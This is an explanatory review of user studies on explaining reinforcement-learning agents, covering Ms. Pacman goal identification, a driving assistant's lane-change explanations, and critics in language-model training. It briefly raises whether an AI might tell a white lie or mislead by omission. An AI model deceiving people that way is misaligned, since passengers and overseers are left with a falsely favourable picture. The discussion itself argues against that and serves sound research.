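Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people tried to identify the goals from four kinds of explanation, a task in which guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. They then rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

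| Explanation | Correct goals | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video ranked first for both accuracy and ratings, so people's ratings were somewhat informative. But they rated a bare statement of the next action almost as highly, even though their accuracy with it was close to chance. For most explanations, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between a person's overall rating and their accuracy. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, so luck had a large effect on their accuracy and would have hidden all but a strong correlation.

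Expected rewards are the only explanation in this group of studies that draws on the value function. They split the agent's expected total reward by when each reward should arrive, whereas reward decomposition splits it by kind. People rated this format lowest on every scale, even though it came second for accuracy. They identified the agent that tried to lose a life about half the time, which raised the format's overall accuracy. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, they were right about 30 per cent of the time.

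The remaining studies compare ways of presenting a policy or justifying a suggestion. They show that the explanations people like most aren't always the ones that help them perform best, but not that this is true of explanations based on values. The Ms. Pacman result is a hint that it might be, but it comes from one technical display that helped with one goal.

### Why an unhelpful explanation can be popular

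People may mistake an easy-to-read explanation for an informative one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this outside reinforcement learning by asking 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the right answers, another received empty explanations that added no new information, and a third received none. In the later test, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups found their explanations equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports no significant difference in satisfaction between empty and useful explanations.

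The highway study only partly supports the idea that readability decides how people rate explanations. If readability did, modified text should have been rated clearly higher than basic text, because it contained the same policy and was easier to read. Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference between the two, although only modified text beat the tree on perceived usefulness.

Confidence is also an unreliable sign of how much an explanation helps. In the Ms. Pacman study, people who felt very confident were right 60 per cent of the time after watching the video, but 21 per cent of the time after reading the next action, slightly worse than guessing. A statement of the next action, such as "The car will change lane", is clear and easy to believe, and a passenger could feel sure they understood it without knowing what the car is trying to do.

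A popular explanation can also be wrong, as when people liked language-model explanations that didn't match the agent. The city experiment suggests that following people's preferences can make them more likely to accept bad advice. But in the earlier part of that research, people were best at rejecting bad advice when it was explained in the format they liked most. In Silva and colleagues' 2022 study, people said they agreed more with wrong suggestions when a decision tree supported them than when a templated sentence did. They didn't accept those suggestions significantly more often, though, so what people say about advice is an imperfect guide to whether they will take it.

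### Reasons to count preference anyway

People may ignore an explanation they dislike, and then it can't help them. One participant in the highway study disliked the text and relied on first impressions of the video instead. People also rated the program badly, but they still improved more than those given modified text. However, they were in a paid study with the explanation on the screen. Outside a study, passengers could switch it off, and none of these experiments gave people that option.

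Satisfaction could also affect whether people adopt a system, which is partly why Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep asking about it. There is little evidence on how large the effect is. In the highway study, people reported a stronger intention to use the agent with modified text than with the program, but the researchers found no such difference between modified text and the tree. The study measured only intentions, after about 20 minutes with a simulation. The city experiment suggests that people may come to accept a format they dislike if it helps them reach their destination, in which case their first reaction would poorly predict what they will use.

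Preference matters most directly when people have no task to perform. A passenger who can't take control of the car doesn't need to predict its next lane change. If an explanation is true and is meant to make the journey more comfortable, a designer mainly needs to know whether the passenger likes it. The rankings in the car experiment are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence about what to tell a driver who may have two seconds to decide whether to take the wheel.

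## What the findings mean for the design of explanation tools

A system that explains an agent's action has to complete four steps, according to Nashed and colleagues:

1. Settle which "why" question the person is asking.
2. Find the causes of the action.
3. Select the causes worth mentioning.
4. Present them in words, pictures or another form that people can understand.

They regard every step as an open research problem. Most of the evidence from user studies concerns selecting causes and presenting them.

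A driving assistant in the hypothetical car could tell a passenger in one sentence what the car predicts will happen, add facts about the current situation if the passenger asks for them, and show a developer the action values split by kind of reward. User studies support some parts of this design, but the rest depends on the designer's judgement.

### Settling which question to answer

A passenger who asks "Why did you change lane?" doesn't say which alternative they have in mind. They may wonder why the car didn't stay behind the truck, or why it didn't wait until after the next junction. In their report on the 2024 seminar, Baier and colleagues include suggestions for identifying the alternative from a working group that included Nashed. A program could assume the smallest departure from what the agent did, offer a list of common alternatives, group similar actions together or learn from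 earlier requests.

A list suits the assistant because driving is a narrow task and passengers' questions will often be alike. This is a judgement, because participants in the car experiment ranked explanations without naming an alternative, so we can't tell from their rankings which question they wanted answered. The assistant could instead compare the car's action with the one that had the second-highest value, as the outcome videos did. But if that action was to change lane one second later, the comparison probably wouldn't answer the passenger's question.

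The assistant also has to give some explanations before anyone asks. Each one takes up the passenger's attention, so the working group recommends giving it only when the benefit outweighs the distraction. It suggests explaining in advance when an action is irreversible, when its possible results differ widely in value, when several actions are about equally good, or when the agent is unsure of its situation. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues point out that an agent could treat explaining as another action to choose.

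The lane change meets the condition about differing results because the values of the states it can lead to have a probability-weighted standard deviation of 4.5, compared with zero for staying in lane. A passenger may therefore find the lane change risky even though it has the higher expected value.

After an action, the working group suggests watching for a large difference between the values of successive states, as a sign that something unlikely has happened. This can give false alarms, because values also change when everything goes to plan. If an agent collects a large reward that it expected, the value of its state may drop immediately afterwards. A better measure of surprise includes the reward and the discount:

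δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, and δ is the result minus the estimate. In the lane change, δ is 1.35 if the car reaches the clear road and −12.15 if it has to brake hard. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is zero, as it should be when the values are correct. The hard braking calls for an explanation, but the reasons for changing lane don't explain it. The passenger needs to be told that a faster car came up from behind.

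Goldman's summary of her large driving study doesn't compare its three notification schedules, so the choice of when to explain is also a judgement.

### Finding the causes

The ranking experiment gives moderate support for testing each fact about the current state by changing it and checking whether the agent still acts the same way. People preferred the facts this test found to those that Elizalde and colleagues' method chose by their effect on value, although the sentences also differed in length. The test works on any policy the assistant can run, including a neural network.

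Future conditions are harder to find. The search in the car experiment needs a list of possible next states, their probabilities and their values, all of which came from a complete MDP. A learned value network doesn't provide this list; it takes in a description of the present situation and returns a number, such as 6.65. The number may be accurate, but it doesn't show which future conditions it reflects, such as a clear road or hard braking, so the assistant needs another source of information to explain it.

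| Addition | What it could show about the 6.65 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The car reaches a clear road in about 90 of 100 runs and brakes hard in about 10 | Real traffic may behave differently |
| World model, a network that predicts the next state | A similar forecast, without a hand-built simulator | Small errors can build up over many steps |
| Labelled reward parts | Speed contributes 8.10, hard braking −0.45 and the manoeuvre −1.00 | The parts don't name events or separate their probability from their cost |

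How much a tool can explain depends on its access to the simulator. Another group at the seminar pointed out that a tool that can only run the simulator can report how rewards vary between runs. If the tool can also read the simulated states, it can estimate when important events will happen and how likely they are, or make video clips of them.

Even a perfect simulator can miss rare events. If a crash happens in one run in a thousand, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 runs will not include one. Yet a crash valued at −1,000 would lower the value of changing lane by about 0.9, nearly as much as the penalty for the manoeuvre. The assistant would then describe the likely futures but leave out one of the main reasons for the value. Developers can reduce this risk by running extra simulations of dangerous situations and weighting the results by how likely those situations are.

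The simulator and the value network can also disagree. Suppose the network gives 6.65, while the simulated runs average 3. A sentence based on the simulator may then forecast the outcome well, even though the car changed lanes because of the network's estimate. That may be enough for a passenger who only wants to know what will happen, but a developer trying to find out why the car changed lanes needs to see both numbers.

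### When the value is wrong

A wrong value can produce an explanation that is persuasive and false. Suppose the car learned to drive in light traffic and now uses a busy motorway, where changing lane leads to hard braking four times in ten instead of once. The true value of changing lane is:

−1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5)) = 2.60

Staying is still worth 5.40 and is now clearly better. But the network's estimate for the lane change is still 6.65, so the car pulls out, and the passenger hears that it did so because it would soon have a clear road ahead. This explanation is easy to understand, gives a sensible purpose, and accurately reports the network's prediction, but the passenger has no way of knowing that the prediction was wrong.

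Saulières describes a scheme that judges explanations partly by fidelity (how closely they match the system's decision-making) and persuasibility (how satisfied users are). The false sentence could do well on both, so a tool that explains with expected outcomes needs a separate check on whether those outcomes happen.

A developer can make this check by comparing predicted with realised returns:

1. Record the value of the chosen action each time the car changes lane.
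2. Add up the rewards that follow, discounted in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 44 steps later counts for less than 1 per cent of its size, so the sum can usually stop around there.
3. Average the difference between the two over many lane changes, separately for light and heavy traffic.

A single lane change proves little, since its return depends heavily on whether the car has to brake hard. In heavy traffic, the realised returns would average 2.60, which is 4.05 below the prediction. After ten lane changes, this average would have a standard error of about 2.1, so the gap could still be due to chance. After a hundred, the standard error would be about 0.7, and the fault would be obvious. Separating light from heavy traffic matters because an overestimate in one could cancel out an underestimate in the other.

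Labelled reward parts help the developer locate the fault. The network predicts 8.10 for speed and −0.45 for hard braking, but in heavy traffic the realised averages are 5.40 and −1.80, so the car brakes hard four times as often as predicted. In the strategy-game study, most people who saw reward bars failed to notice that the agent's values overstated a risk, which is a good reason to show realised returns beside the predictions.

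This comparison covers only the actions the agent takes. If the network undervalues staying behind the truck, the car will never stay, and its driving records will contain no evidence of the mistake. The developer would have to make the car stay in some simulated runs and compare the returns from those runs too.

### Selecting what to mention

The seminar's working group divides selection into two choices. A designer can save computing time by deciding which type of reason to look for before the program computes anything. The program then chooses among the reasons it finds. For the assistant, the designer picks future conditions for the passenger's first sentence, present facts for the follow-up and rewards for the developer.

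The ranking experiment supports leaving rewards and probabilities out of the first sentence of a passenger's explanation, but not putting future conditions ahead of present facts, since the framework's two explanations tied. Future conditions could come first because a passenger can see the truck through the windscreen but can't see where the car is heading. However, a passenger can check a present fact at once, and drivers who read present facts made the fewest requests to take over. The evidence supports either order equally. A version for drivers would need its own test, because a person's role may affect how they react to future conditions.

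Selecting by influence also creates a problem of omission, because a program that reports only the highest-scoring future state, the clear road, leaves out the danger of hard braking. Seminar participants discussing whether an AI system might ever tell a white lie noted that omission can be a form of lying. The assistant could mention a danger whenever its combined probability and severity pass a set limit, by adding that the car may have to brake if a faster one comes up behind. No study shows that passengers want this addition, and it could make the explanation less popular. The argument for including it is that the shorter explanation gives passengers too favourable a picture.

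How many reasons an explanation should give is also a matter of judgement, because none of the studies varied the number while keeping everything else the same. The working group considers user studies by far the most promising way to settle such choices.

### Presenting it to passengers and developers

Nashed and colleagues do not claim that their sentence template is better than other templates or forms of communication, so the evidence for the assistant's displays comes partly from other studies.

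| Display | For the lane change | What user studies support | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's first sentence | The car is changing lane because the road ahead will soon be clear. | Preferring future conditions to rewards and probabilities | Giving future conditions before present facts |
| Passenger's follow-up | A slow truck was ahead and the left lane was empty. | Including present facts, which tied for first | Waiting until the passenger asks |
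| Developer's chart | Advantage of changing lane: speed +2.70, hard braking −0.45, manoeuvre −1.00 | Using bars to show an agent's priorities | Assuming that developers benefit as other participants did |

The assistant doesn't show the passenger the 6.65. The evidence supports this choice well, since people without training in machine learning consistently benefited little from action values shown alone. If a passenger asks for a number, the robot trial suggests that the chance of completing the whole manoeuvre without hard braking is a better one to give, though nobody has shown this for a car.

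Developers can use more complicated displays. The seminar's group on simulation expects them to investigate decisions with tools that take skill to operate, while end users are likely to need a summary. A chart for developers could therefore split each bar into a probability, a penalty and a discount. For hard braking, these would be 0.1, 5 and 0.9, which together make −0.45. This would remove the main ambiguity of reward bars but make the chart harder to read, and even simple charts confused some participants.

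People also differ in which format suits them. Participants at the seminar suggested starting with a model of a typical user and adapting it as the person uses the system. For a passenger with no task to perform, the assistant can use whichever format the person chooses. For a driver, the designer should first test which formats lead to good decisions about taking over, then let the driver choose only among those.

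### Which current agents have a value function

The assistant's developer chart assumes that the car has a value function and uses it to choose actions. This is true of an agent that plans with an MDP or learns by Q-learning. Some agents use values as part of a search. *Le Critique* (2026) cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing programs in which a value network helped guide the search for good moves.

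Whether an agent built on a large language model has a learned value function for explanations to draw on depends on how developers train it. They usually call this function a critic. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a critic estimates the expected future reward at every position in the text, and that developers use these estimates to guide changes to the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training method, includes a critic.

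Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores +0.75 and the others score −0.25. One version of the method uses these scores directly, while another adjusts them for how much the rewards vary. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training produces no estimate of how well a half-finished attempt is going.

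*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the model DeepSeek-R1 performed well with GRPO. Critics take up memory, complicate the software and can give unreliable value estimates, but interest in them has since revived. The paper compares PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up with more. On long command-line tasks, PPO led with 512 attempts per update and the methods tied with 2,048, though each setting had only one training run. Longer tasks require more computation per attempt, so developers may have more reason to use critics as agents take on longer work.

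Even when a critic helped train the policy, the finished policy picks each token without it. If a developer keeps the critic, its estimates can show how well the agent is likely to do, but unlike the highest Q-value in Q-learning, they don't directly give the reason for an action. The developer also has to keep the critic that matches the final policy, because an earlier one estimates how well an earlier version of the agent would do.

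Research on critics points to three further difficulties for anyone who wants to explain an agent with them:

- PPO critics can distinguish between whole responses but fail to track how value changes within one, according to *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). Such a critic might help to identify which of two answers is more likely to be right, but it couldn't support a claim that a particular step improved the agent's chances.
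- Some critics see information hidden from the agent. In Wei and colleagues' maths experiments, the critic received the correct answer and a solution. A car's critic might similarly know about a cyclist whom the car's sensors can't detect. An explanation that cited the cyclist would give a reason the car couldn't have had.
- A critic may produce words without explaining the agent. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained a critic that reasons in text before giving its estimate, which improved the estimates. The text is about the critic's judgement of the agent's prospects, and the agent may have acted for other reasons.

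*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a critic for mathematical reasoning whose value, after calibration, approximates the probability that the answer will be correct. Non-experts in the robot trial found this kind of number useful. A developer could check it by seeing whether the agent succeeds in about 70 per cent of the cases where the critic gives 0.7.

Developers can explain an agent's actions by naming future states even if the agent has no critic. They can run the agent several times from the same point in a copy of its environment and report what usually happens next. The findings of the car experiment don't depend on the agent having a critic, because participants never saw a value. But participants were judging a car on a motorway, and it is unknown whether people would like the same kind of explanation from a language-model agent that edits files or runs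 commands.

### Testing explanations with the people who will use them

The seminar participants agreed that no single explanation suits everyone, and that designers should start from the goal of the user or of the human-AI team. In their overview, Baier and colleagues add that an agent may need to challenge one user and help a team cooperate, and that these goals call for different explanations. They also want explanations to take account of what the user already knows, and to cover changes of plan and events that the agent's model left out. The assistant cannot yet explain such an event, for example an object falling from the truck, because its simulator would never have produced it.

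Saulières and the seminar participants make recommendations on evaluation, though the overview does not. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, which covers work up to 2024, only 55 compared their method with another, and only 55 included a user study. Saulières calls for more comparisons, more user studies and better measures of quality, and argues that every method should be tested in at least one user study. Saulières also considers a good interface as important as a good method. The studies of diagrams, text and charts support this view, because the format often affected people's ratings and performance.

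At the seminar, a group on evaluation proposed a shared set of tools called the "xAI gym". Researchers would combine a standard environment and agent with an event to explain, a goal for the explanation and a way of measuring success. The group wanted the result to be a profile of several qualities rather than a single score, because researchers might try to maximize a score without learning anything about explanations. It also suggested that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, to make it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

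User studies are expensive, so some participants suggested using language models instead of people. The models might catch confusing sentences at lower cost. But a language model may correctly interpret a list of probabilities that a passenger would find useless, so its answers can't replace a study of what passengers prefer.

Another group proposed asking people to solve a similar problem or teach the solution to someone else, as a stronger test than asking whether they understood. Researchers could run such a test on the driving assistant with the faulty value for heavy traffic. Some developers would see only the reward bars, others would also see the realised returns, and researchers would count how many in each group found the fault. Passengers would watch lane changes in light and heavy traffic, both explained by the same sentence about a clear road, and then predict how often the car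 would have to brake. If they gave the same prediction for both, they would have missed the danger because of the explanation, even if they rated it highly.
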